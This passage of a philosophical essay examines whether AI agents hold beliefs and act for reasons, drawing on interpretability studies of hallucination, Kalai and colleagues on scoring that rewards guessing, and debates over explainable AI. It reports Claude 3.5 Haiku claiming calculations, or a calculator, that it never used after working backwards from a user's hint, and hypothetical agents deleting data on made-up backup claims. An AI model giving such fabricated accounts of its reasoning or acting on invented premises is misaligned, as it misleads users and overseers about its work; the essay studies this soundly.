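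A user's request can also introduce a false premise, sometimes without stating it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, which assumes that one of them is. The paper suggests that this question may mislead some models because such questions are rare in training text.

A model's written reasoning can hide how much the user's request influenced it. In one experiment, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the answer was 4. The model can't work out that cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this, and presented the 0.8 as support for the answer 4. Researchers who traced the computation found that the model had started from the user's 4 and worked backwards to 0.8. When they suppressed the internal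 components for "4" or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

Training text also contains errors, and models can reproduce them. Some researchers use "hallucination" only for output that has no basis in the training text or the user's input, which excludes these errors. They still count as hallucinated premises in the sense defined earlier, because recall that reproduces an error doesn't track the fact. But a model that repeats one is in much the same position as the agent in case B, which relied on an incorrect log.

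### Failed recall

If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise, it apologises and declines to name a sport.

Researchers who traced this difference in 2025 found that declining is the model's default. Any question from a user activates internal components that favour a reply such as "I can't answer that", and an unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name activates other components that suppress the first set, and the model answers. To test this account, the researchers switched on the components for familiar names during the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those components during the question about Jordan, the model's reply sometimes expressed uncertainty.

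But a model can recognise a name without being able to recall the fact the user wants. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The components for familiar names were weakly active, which was apparently enough to stop the model from declining by default. When the researchers strongly suppressed these components, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher.

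Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into separate components. They found components that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing. An earlier version of the paper reports that adjusting these components could make a model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about unfamiliar things when it would otherwise have refused.

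The account of Haiku is incomplete. The researchers had to change the model's activity a great deal to get clear effects, and activating the components for unfamiliar names didn't stop the model from answering the question about Jordan. Case C also doesn't depend on a name, but it may have a related explanation. Without the chat format that triggers the default, Haiku completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball", because a sentence like that usually goes on to name a sport. Similarly, a sentence about last night's backup usually goes on to say that the backup completed.

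### Why training encourages guesses

Kalai and colleagues attribute such guesses to how developers train and test models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to assign probabilities that match a very large body of text. They prove that pretraining can be expected to produce errors even if the text contains none.

Their proof compares writing with the task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half of the statements to be sorted are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are random errors. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of plausible statements that are valid and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. A language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}}$ is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that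 what it writes is an error, then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta .$$

The fraction is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a person's birthday, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The term $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is, as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives them.

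To see why the inequality holds, suppose the model wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors. Each of these has a probability above the threshold of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model writes. Suppose it also wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid text. If the model is well calibrated, about a tenth of what it writes must then fall below the threshold. Most of that tenth must be errors, because there are few valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. In total, errors make up at least about a fifth of what the model writes. This is twice the sorting error, which is a tenth because the statements to be sorted are half errors and half valid, and the model sorts a tenth of each half wrongly.

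Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this idea to argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

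This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text poorly, so $\delta$ would be large and the inequality would no longer imply any errors. Later training could therefore teach a model to write "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues think this training often fails because of how developers score models. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, guessing earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten well-known tests they examined gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

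They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points on average, which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be correct loses one point on average.

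The argument about scoring explains guesses about birthdays well, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of tests, not a comparison of models trained under different rules. It explains case C less well, because the agent there could have read the log instead of guessing or admitting ignorance. Still, one of the nine tests, SWE-bench, scores software repairs by whether they pass a set of checks, so an agent that stops and reports a problem gets no credit.

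### Premises the model wrote itself

Attention can draw on a guess the model has already written just as it draws on a log. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier reviews list such "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination. They don't think writing one word at a time is itself the problem, since people also speak that way. That seems right about the original error, but the error becomes a premise in the later steps, when the model draws on it.

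Another version of the cosine problem is close to case C. The user gave no hint, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one. The researchers also found no sign of a real calculation inside the model, although their method could have missed one.

A model's own text can also affect how confident it is. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write solutions to mathematics problems. They cut off each solution at successive points and asked the model whether it could solve the problem correctly. As a measure of its confidence they used

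$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})},$$

where each $P$ is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The more of its own reasoning the model had to go on, the closer $J$ came to 1 in cases where it finally answered yes, and to 0 where it finally answered no. In this experiment the researchers checked how well $J$ predicted the model's final yes or no, and not whether the solution was right. So the result shows that confidence becomes firmer as the model writes, which would happen with a bad solution as well as a good one if the model ended up saying yes.

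### Signals of truth and uncertainty inside the model

Researchers have spent several years looking for internal signals like the one in case E. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* cites two 2023 studies that claimed to find an internal distinction between true and false statements, as well as a critique by Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann arguing that these studies are flawed.

A probe may extract information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes of the model's activity identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a probe might have learned the rules and worked out the position from the moves, even if the model hadn't. The researchers therefore altered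 the model's activity to represent a piece as having changed colour. The model's predicted moves changed to match, which is strong evidence that it was using its own representation of the board.

Kamath and colleagues ran a similar test on a property closer to truth. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and found an internal component that marked 1945 as the correct answer and directed attention to the letter beside it. They could steer the model's choice by weakening this mark on 1945 and adding it to a wrong year, so the model used the mark to select its answer. But this was a single question with three options, and being the correct option on a list is a narrower property than being true.

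Fu and colleagues looked for the part of a model that judges whether it can answer a question. They scrambled the subject of a question, restored the model's normal activity one layer at a time, and measured how much its yes-or-no judgement recovered. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Earlier research found that models retrieve the facts about one-third of the way through.

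This separation matters when a model learns new facts. After Fu and colleagues trained seven models on such facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but in six of them $J$ became a worse guide to which questions the model could answer. The usual measure is the probability that a question the model gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while this measure fell from 0.739 to 0.519. Training the updated model on judgements about what it could answer raised the measure to 0.790, with accuracy at 50%.

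These were fairly small models answering factual questions, not agents. Even so, Fu and colleagues show that a model's estimate of its own knowledge can lag behind its actual knowledge. An internal signal of "unconfirmed", as in case E, might correctly reflect that the agent hasn't read the log, or it might be unreliable. Finding such a signal therefore wouldn't by itself show that the model knew better than it wrote.

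### What would make a premise a belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think a language model has beliefs only if it has internal states of the right kind. A simpler argument for beliefs in language models is that they seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone who knows something also believes it. Hofweber and colleagues think this argument is too simple, because we can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, even though the snow doesn't know anything about animals.

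Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the common sceptical argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They argue that a system's training objective doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things. A model may likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

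Hofweber and colleagues have a different worry, which arises even if models do represent the world. They hold that beliefs, unlike imaginings, have truth as their standard of correctness. Someone who imagines that he is the head chef at a French restaurant isn't making a mistake, but if he falsely believes it, his belief is defective. Pretraining instead sets the standard of matching the training text. A simplified and inaccurate picture of the world meets that standard if it helps the model match the text. But developers usually train models further, partly on people's ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that when those ratings reward truthfulness, the model's states can acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs.

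The part of this argument about pretraining may prove too much, because if the process that shaped a state determines its standard of correctness, the standard for human beliefs should be reproductive success. If the standard for human beliefs is truth for some other reason, such as the role they play in reasoning, truth might be the standard for a pretrained model's states for the same reason.

Having truth as a standard isn't enough for belief, either. A guess is also wrong if it is false, but you can guess that a coin will land heads without believing that it will. This matters for case C because the scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe rewards guesses. The agent in that case might have acted on a guess, or on an assumption it didn't believe, as in Hyman's example of the absent student.

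One way to distinguish a belief from a guess is to ask how the agent would behave in other situations. On the dispositional account, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your other beliefs were true. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this account to language agents, which combine a language model with stored records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, where researchers gave each agent a written backstory and a growing file of memories. The model chose relevant memories from the file and used them to plan the agent's day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentences in this file are the best candidates for the agent's beliefs.

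On this view, the agent could believe "last night's backup completed" in all five backup cases, including those in which it made the sentence up, but only if it also has the right dispositions. If it would also tell the user that the data were safe and cancel a second backup as unnecessary, it is disposed to act as if the backup had completed. The case for belief is weaker if it would write the opposite as soon as someone asked whether it was sure. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The model was disposed to produce a date, but not to act as if Kalai had been born on any particular one.

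Interpretationism gives similar results. On this view, a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Its defenders include Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Davidson, who did most to establish psychologism about reasons, therefore had an account of belief that requires no particular inner mechanism. Goldstein and Levinstein say that coding agents fit this view naturally. Such an agent breaks a task into parts, runs tests and tries something else when a plan fails. The obvious description is that it wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the state of the code.

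Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional account is stricter, because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief. If AI systems can't have such experiences, he would count an agent with the right behaviour and reasoning as at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that we could know that intelligent aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. That is plausible, and most theories of belief don't require consciousness.

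According to representationalism, a believer must have an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the right part in its reasoning and behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for such a state in a language model. The representation should be accurate where we expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model must use it in producing text. A representation is more like a belief the better it meets these conditions.

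Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because its behaviour is weak evidence of what it believes. We can offer a person a choice of bets to find out which of two things she thinks more likely, but a language model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They also wrote that language models don't plan for the long term. Coding agents now do, so there is more behaviour to go on than there was in 2024. Behaviour still can't settle case E, because the agent acts exactly as it does in case C.

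None of the signals described above clearly meets all four conditions. The mark on 1945 meets the condition of use, but only for one question. The components for familiar names affect what the model writes, but they led to a false answer about Karpathy, and they indicate familiarity with a name rather than the truth of a statement. The judgement that Fu and colleagues studied is about whether the model can answer, and it became less accurate when the model learned new facts. So researchers have found some of what a belief would require in a language model, but not yet a general representation of truth that guides what the model writes.

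The choice of account matters most in case E. The agent writes that the backup completed and acts accordingly, so a dispositionalist has some reason to say it believes this. A representationalist would ask whether the signal for "unconfirmed" normally guides the model. If it does, the written sentence doesn't express what the model believes. The sentence and the signal might also both reflect beliefs, which would then be incoherent. Hofweber and colleagues would call that irrational if norms of coherence apply to the model. Otherwise the model is arational, like a toaster, and the mismatch isn't a failure of reasoning.

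### What could serve as a desire

Davidson and Smith also require a desire or some other pro attitude. In the backup cases, the obvious candidate is the user's request to free disk space, which is part of the model's input throughout the run. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly treat the goals written into an agent's description as its desires. One of the agents in Smallville had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited all the residents, asked what they would like to do there and included their suggestions in its plans. Without that goal, it would be hard to see what its conversations had in common.

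This also matches Smith's idea that a desire is a state the world has to fit. If its first deletion leaves the disk nearly full, a well-functioning agent looks for something else to delete.

Goldstein and Levinstein raise several doubts about whether such goals are desires. One is that the user sets them. This seems a weak objection, since an employee can want to finish a report only because her manager asked for it. Another is that many agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones. But an agent may keep its goal and its picture of the server long enough to act on them within a single run, and the agents in Smallville stored their memories from one day to the next.

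A more serious doubt is that pretraining, later training, standing instructions and the user's request all shape what an agent does, and they may have no clear order of priority. In the backup cases, the request gives the agent a reason to delete files, while its training and instructions presumably discourage it from destroying customers' data. If the agent's behaviour reflects whichever influence is stronger at the time, it may not have a coherent set of desires. But people also have conflicting desires and don't always rank them, so the difference would have to be one of degree, and nobody has shown that agents fall short of what desire requires.

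On some theories of desire, these systems would lack desires for another reason. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If a model can't feel pleasure, then on this theory it has no desires, however persistently it works toward a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could be moved by duty without taking any pleasure in it.

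### Instability and role-play

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs and desires. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour. This is a problem for dispositionalists and interpretationists, who need a stable pattern of behaviour to explain. It is also a problem for representationalists, because an internal state that guides a model under one wording but not another hardly plays the role of a belief.

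They consider two replies. The first is that each session with a model creates a separate agent. An agent playing chess with you wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another agent is writing in a different session. This reply accounts well for differences between sessions, and an agent that deletes a database needs to hold its beliefs for only one session. It doesn't help if small changes in wording alter the agent's behaviour within the session, or if the agent would have written the opposite had the user worded the same request slightly differently.

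The other reply is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its text varies because it doesn't always write what it believes. This could be true, but behaviour alone gives little support for it, because almost any behaviour would count as stable if we assume enough hidden goals and insincere statements. Supporting it requires evidence from inside the model that the belief stays the same when the text varies, and existing probes provide little.

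Instability also suggests that a language model may be playing whatever role its input gives it. The text of a run casts it as a competent assistant who checks logs, and such an assistant would write that the backup completed. An actor playing Othello says that Desdemona has been unfaithful, but nobody thinks he believes it. In Hofweber and colleagues' terms, his statement is more like imagining than believing, because it is not a mistake merely for being false.

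But the actor knows that he is on a stage, and offstage he doesn't act on what Othello thinks. An agent's deletion removes a real file, and there may be no other setting in which the model treats the backup as unconfirmed. If there is one, such as a different request, the comparison with acting has some force. If the model would treat the backup as complete in every setting where that mattered, it would be hard to say how its role differed from a belief.

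## Whether a system without a mind can have motivating reasons

Non-psychologists hold that the woman's reason for leaving the party is something about a train, rather than a mental state. If they are right, perhaps an AI agent can act for reasons whether or not it believes anything.

Even if an agent's reasons are facts rather than mental states, it doesn't automatically follow that a system without a mind can have them. Mountains aren't mental states, but only someone with a mind can admire one. Philosophers dispute whether an agent's reasons are her mental states or things she needs mental states to appreciate. Both views require her to have mental states, which Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, describes as a rare point of agreement in this field. He challenges this consensus with examples of companies, courts and football teams.

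### How a company could act for a reason

When Amazon bought the supermarket chain Whole Foods, its managers could tell shareholders that the purchase fitted a strategy of entering the grocery business. Silver thinks that this kind of explanation gives Amazon's motivating reason. It makes sense of the purchase as the train makes sense of the woman's departure.

The standard causal theory of action, which descends from Davidson, makes it hard to see how Amazon could act. In a version that Silver takes from Jesús Aguilar and Andrei Buckareff, something an agent does is an action if and only if mental events of the right kind cause it in the right way and explain it. Those events must either be the agent's reasons or "mediate" them. The second option allows a reason to be a fact or proposition that the agent grasps through its mental states.

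Defenders of group action usually reply that Amazon does have mental states. They rely on functionalism, the theory that to be in a mental state is to be in a state with the right causal role. On this view, if something in Amazon makes it behave as though there is money to be made in groceries, Amazon believes that there is. Silver doubts that this will persuade opponents, because a famous objection to functionalism is about a group. Ned Block imagined the citizens of China interacting in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain, and many people find it obvious that the nation would not feel pain.

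Silver therefore replaces "mental" with "internal". On his revised theory, CTA*, an entity $S$ performs an action $A$ if and only if a suitable internal event causes $S$'s doing $A$ in the right way and explains it. This event must not itself be an action, and it must mediate or constitute $S$'s reasons for $A$. He argues that mental states matter to action because they make behaviour responsive to reasons, so anything else that did this would serve as well, even if it lacked the rest of a belief's causal role.

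In Amazon's case, employees do the job. Analysts looked for companies that fitted the strategy, directors judged the proposed purchase against it, and other staff carried out the purchase. They had their own reasons for coming to work, but they would cite the strategy to explain their work on Whole Foods. Since they are parts of Amazon, what happens in them is internal to Amazon. Silver accepts that if Amazon has no desires, it is strictly false that the company bought the chain because it wanted to sell groceries. But Amazon could still have bought the chain because doing so fitted the strategy.

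He borrows a test from work on moral responsibility to show that groups respond to their reasons. An agent that responds to reasons would recognise and act on a sufficient reason to do something else in a high enough proportion of the possible situations where it had one. Suppose Amazon's analysts had found that Whole Foods was worth buying only below a certain price. If the sellers had insisted on more, Amazon would presumably not have bought it.

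If the test left out the words "recognise" and "because of it", a thermostat would pass, since it turns the heating off when the room is warm and would have left it on if the room had been cold. But including them assumes that we know what it is for something without a mind to recognise a reason. This question is easy to overlook with Amazon, because its analysts and directors are the ones who recognise the reasons.

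Silver calls his position functionalism about reasons and thinks it is easier to accept than functionalism about the mind. We know from experience what pain is like, so we can imagine something that has the causal role of pain without the feeling. But we first understand motivating reasons through their role, and then ask what in us plays it. Silver assumes that acting for a reason doesn't require any special feeling. If he is right, lacking such a feeling doesn't prevent a group from acting for a reason. Carl Ginet, however, holds that every action comes with an experience of acting. Silver replies that such an experience may be typical of human actions without being part of action in general. Even if Silver is right about feelings, someone might object that a group lacks the attitude of taking a consideration to count in favour of what it does. Darwall made a similar objection about human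 beings when he argued that a desire and a means-end belief may not be enough for acting for a reason.

### Taking the people out

Silver's argument about Amazon may not extend to language models, which have no employees. Someone who thinks reasons require a mind could accept everything Silver says about Amazon and conclude only that something without a mind of its own can act for reasons by relying on the minds of others.

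Silver also imagines a case in which people do less. Software takes in a firm's market position, works out which strategy would best meet the firm's targets, and issues instructions. Employees would have to read the instructions before anything happened, but the software alone would mediate the firm's reasons. Silver thinks this would still be the firm's action. In a note, he adds that engineers could design robots that have goals and behave on the basis of how their behaviour bears on those goals.

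A robot's behaviour may still depend on human minds, because people wrote its software. Sandis divides the causes of a robot's behaviour into structuring causes, which come from its programming, and triggering causes, which come from its environment. For example, an engineer connects a thermostat to the boiler so that the heating goes off at 21 degrees, and the room reaching that temperature then triggers the switch. If anyone had a reason for the heating to go off then, it was the engineer.

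This answer works less well when the programmers didn't foresee what the system would respond to. A chess program moves its bishop because a knight is attacking it. The programmers wrote a rule for evaluating positions but never thought about this attack, so it can't have been their reason for the move, just as a timetable the woman has never heard of can't be her reason for leaving. The attack was therefore either the program's own reason or nobody's.

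Silver thinks that appreciating a reason requires representing how one's behaviour bears on one's goals. In a note about termites, he accepts that they respond to their surroundings and may even represent them, but he doubts that they meet this requirement. A thermostat doesn't meet it. A chess program that compares the positions to which different moves would lead much more plausibly does. An agent that writes "deleting the duplicate frees four gigabytes and loses nothing" has put the relation between action and goal into words, though that sentence may not guide what the agent does.

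### The reasons of a hiring system

*From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea of a motivating reason directly to software. Its main example is Herbert, a personnel manager who makes hiring decisions with the help of a program that ranks applicants. Herbert puts April among the best three because of her grades at Yale, her experience and her knowledge of a foreign language, but the program doesn't. The program may be biased against her as a Black woman, or its ranking may reflect a pattern of people with her combination of strengths soon leaving for better jobs. Herbert's own reasons aren't conclusive and he can't tell which explanation is right, so any decision he makes will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that he isn't directly responsible for such a decision.

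Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs to know what information the program actually relied on, true or false, because the program can be wrong. They call this information the program's motivating reason. According to the usual definition, a motivating reason favours the action in the agent's eyes. Baum and colleagues keep that phrase but don't take it to imply that the agent is aware of anything. On their functional account, a system's motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining its output. If the program ranks April low because its data wrongly record that she has little experience, its reason is that she has little experience.

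One piece of information can play several roles. In one version of the story, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The program therefore stops counting Yale in April's favour, and it also counts the bribe against her, as a sign that she lacks integrity. Herbert agrees that Yale no longer counts, but he thinks a family that can pay such bribes would be useful to the company. Herbert and the program start from the same facts but differ on what those facts favour.

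The difference between these roles is easier to see in an invented scoring rule. Let $Y$ be 1 if an applicant went to Yale and 0 if not, and let $B$ be 1 if the applicant's family bribed a university and 0 if not. The program shortlists anyone who scores above 2. Here are three rules it might use:

| Rule | Effect of the bribe | April's score | Her score without the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3Y(1-B) - 2B$ | Cancels the points for Yale and counts against her | −2 | 3 |
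| $3Y(1-B)$ | Only cancels the points for Yale | 0 | 3 |
| $3Y - 2B$ | Only counts against her | 1 | 3 |

All three rules reject April, but each would have shortlisted her without the bribe. If Herbert learns only that she would have been shortlisted without it, he can't tell which role the bribe played. Baum and colleagues make this point about counterfactual explanations.

The three rules also shortlist the same people, Yale graduates whose families paid no bribe. If Herbert sees only the shortlists, he can't tell which rule the program uses, however many applicants he tests. He would have to see the scores or the rule itself. But the rules treat the bribe differently, so there is a fact about how the program uses this information even when he can't learn it from the recommendations.

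The same example shows that, on the functional account, even a formula with two variables has motivating reasons and can treat one piece of information as cancelling another. Baum and colleagues accept something close to this, writing in a note that AI systems reason in a "deflationary" sense if they are disposed to reach certain conclusions given certain premises. By that standard the formula reasons, and a thermostat seems to as well. In such simple cases, attributing a reason to the system adds nothing to a description of its input and its rule.

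Real systems may have millions of parameters, which makes their reasons hard to find. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that such a system may contain no decision process of the relevant kind, or that people may be unable to find or understand it. They reply that explanations of human actions are useful even though they simplify far more complex processes. They also suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same results as the original for similar inputs, and using it to identify the reasons. LIME, an existing method, builds simple models of this kind. If it shows that a program labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in it, the user learns that the program is making a mistake.

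But a simpler system can match every output and still give the wrong reason, as any of the three scoring rules would if it stood in for another. *Justifiability and AI* repeats an earlier charge that such methods are "fool's gold", because they don't let users see what is happening inside the original model. On that view, a good explanation should supply motivating reasons. This criticism concerns how to find out what information a system used, and it leaves open whether that information counts as the system's reason.

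### Graff's objection

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025), Joris Graff argues against Baum and colleagues and against Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*. Zerilli holds that an explanation of an automated decision often needs only to track the system's behaviour in the terms people ordinarily use for one another, such as what they believe and want. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither fits opaque models.

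One family of accounts, which includes Davidson's and Smith's, grounds reasons in an agent's causal or dispositional states. Graff argues that motivating reasons involve normative attitudes, and that it is unclear how the states of an opaque model could ground these attitudes. When Herbert counts Yale in April's favour, he thinks it is a good thing in an applicant, whereas the scoring rule multiplies a variable by three. A rival firm could use the same rule unchanged to list people it should avoid, perhaps because they would be too expensive. Whether the three points count for or against hiring someone depends on what people do with the score.

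The other family is interpretative theories, on which a reason explanation shows what seemed good about a decision from the decision-maker's own perspective. Anyone who gives such an explanation should be able to say accurately, if asked, why the decision-maker saw things that way, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. We can ask why Herbert values a well-connected family, and he might answer that such families bring in clients. If we ask why the hiring program cares about integrity, we can only describe how its developers built and trained it. Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better, and that talk of their reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the systems too much.

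The objection from interpretation is convincing for the hiring program. The objection from normative attitudes has less force against Baum and colleagues, because they never claimed that the program has them. They use "motivating reason" for information that plays a certain role, and Graff can agree that the program uses information in that way. Much of this disagreement might disappear if both sides stopped using the word "reason", which is the test Cunningham applied to Davidson's critics.

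Graff's warning about users would still apply. Suppose Herbert is told that the program rejected April because the bribe suggests a lack of integrity. He will expect it to mark down an applicant who lied about her last job, as a person concerned about integrity would. But the scoring rule has no variable for lying. It responds to bribes, and "integrity" is only the word someone chose to describe that response.

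Eva Schmidt and Kevin Baum, two of the four philosophers who proposed the functional account, have since defended it further. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, they and their colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain an AI system's outputs by its practical reasons. They start from the premise that people use these systems because the systems serve them well. Schmidt presented the idea at Utrecht University's 2026 workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*. She says in the programme that such explanations can describe what really drives a system's outputs and need not be "convenient fictions".

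The 2022 paper suggests how the premise might help. According to the paper, a system that works well responds to facts that really favour its recommendations, and does so in many different situations, so its success isn't luck. An explanation of that success would be incomplete without those facts. If a program keeps finding good engineers, for example, it is presumably responding to something that makes them good.

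This is a good argument that a system's outputs can depend on the facts that favour them. It doesn't show that the system takes those facts to favour anything, which is what Graff says is missing. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, and smoke is a good reason to sound an alarm, but few people would say the alarm sounds for that reason.

### Agents that state and revise their premises

Graff's objection is about explanations of opaque models that classify things, such as applicants or images. A language-model agent can do more than classify. Suppose a user asks one to free disk space. It writes that two files are identical and that deleting one would therefore lose nothing. It then compares them, finds a difference, writes that it was wrong, and keeps both.

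This agent comes much closer to meeting the interpretative conditions. It has a recognisable concern, because it is working towards what the user asked for. If the user asks why it prefers deleting duplicates to deleting old logs, it can give a consideration that favours one over the other. Graff also requires such answers to be accurate, but a fluent answer may be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku presented 0.8 as a cosine it had calculated, but it had worked backwards from the user's answer.

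A researcher could test whether the sentence about the identical files moved an agent of this kind by changing the sentence, running the model again from that point, and seeing whether it still deletes one of them. If it deletes the file whatever the sentence is, the sentence did not move it. A single change in behaviour wouldn't be enough to show that the sentence did move it, since a language model may respond to an irrelevant change of wording. It would be better evidence if the agent still deleted the file when the researcher rephrased the claim, but kept it when the researcher replaced the claim with its denial, because the action would then depend on what the sentence means.

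A test like this could also help answer Graff's question about normative attitudes. If the agent takes the files' being identical to favour deleting one, it should drop the plan when it learns that they differ. It should also drop the plan if they are identical but the user wants two copies, and reason the same way about other duplicates. An agent that did all this would treat the consideration as a reason in a richer sense than the scoring rule does. Whether it would then have a normative attitude depends on whether such an attitude is more than this pattern of responses.

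Jan Broersen, who supervised Graff's doctoral thesis, seems to think that deliberation is also missing. In the programme for the Utrecht University workshop, he says that language models generate behaviour "without engaging in deliberative agency", and he connects this with their avoiding some of the most harmful human biases. But if deliberating means setting out considerations and doing what they support, the agent with the duplicate files appears to deliberate, so a sceptic has to say what else deliberation involves.

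One possible answer is that people who explain a decision often go on to regulate their own conduct by the explanation. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* uses this point against the argument that human decisions are just as opaque as those of AI systems. If Herbert says he turned April down for lack of experience, he will feel some pressure to treat the next inexperienced applicant the same way. A separate tool that explains a classifier's outputs has no such effect on the classifier.

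A language-model agent is somewhere in between. The premises it writes stay in its input and can constrain what it does later, but this influence ends with the session unless the software stores the text. Silver cites Philip Pettit's view that a company's spokesperson speaks with authority for the company and commits it to acting accordingly, rather than merely reporting what its members think. If Amazon's spokesperson gives a reason for buying Whole Foods, shareholders can hold Amazon to it the following year, whereas an agent's statement creates no comparable commitment for the next session.

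Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draws a more favourable conclusion from Robert Brandom's philosophy of language. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment that the speaker may have to defend or withdraw if others challenge it. Marchettoni argues that an AI system can belong to the "space of reasons" if it can play this game of giving and asking for reasons, and that the complexity of its neural network is no obstacle. The hiring program can't do this, but a language-model agent can at least make the moves, such as defending or withdrawing a claim. It does so well only if it responds to the merits of a challenge, rather than withdrawing true claims as readily as false ones whenever a user objects.

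A system's outputs also have to mean something before we can ask for its reasons. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses a system that classifies a woman called Lucie as high risk. We need to know exactly what it said about her before we can ask why it said it, and its reasons must have content too. This is a difficulty for a program that outputs a number. It seems smaller for a language model, because "the two files are identical" means something in English whatever is going on inside the model. But the same sentence would mean the same thing on a scrap of paper, which has no reasons. The public meaning of the words identifies the premise the agent would be acting on, but doesn't show that it acts on one.

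In his 2026 thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on opacity. He uses Wittgenstein's idea of a form of life to argue that current AI systems, and those of the foreseeable future, have no moral reasons. According to a summary in Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he thinks people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from each other and hold each other responsible, and AI systems aren't full members. This would apply to an agent that writes out its premises as much as to a classifier. But it is an argument about moral reasons, and an agent that deletes a duplicate to save space needn't be making a moral judgement. Even if acting out of fairness requires a moral community, acting on the fact that a disk is full might not.

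Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that something without consciousness could perform actions, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons, which is a stronger claim than this reply requires. If she is right, an AI system's lack of experience wouldn't by itself prevent it from acting for reasons of any kind. Her argument doesn't cover Graff's requirement, which is social.

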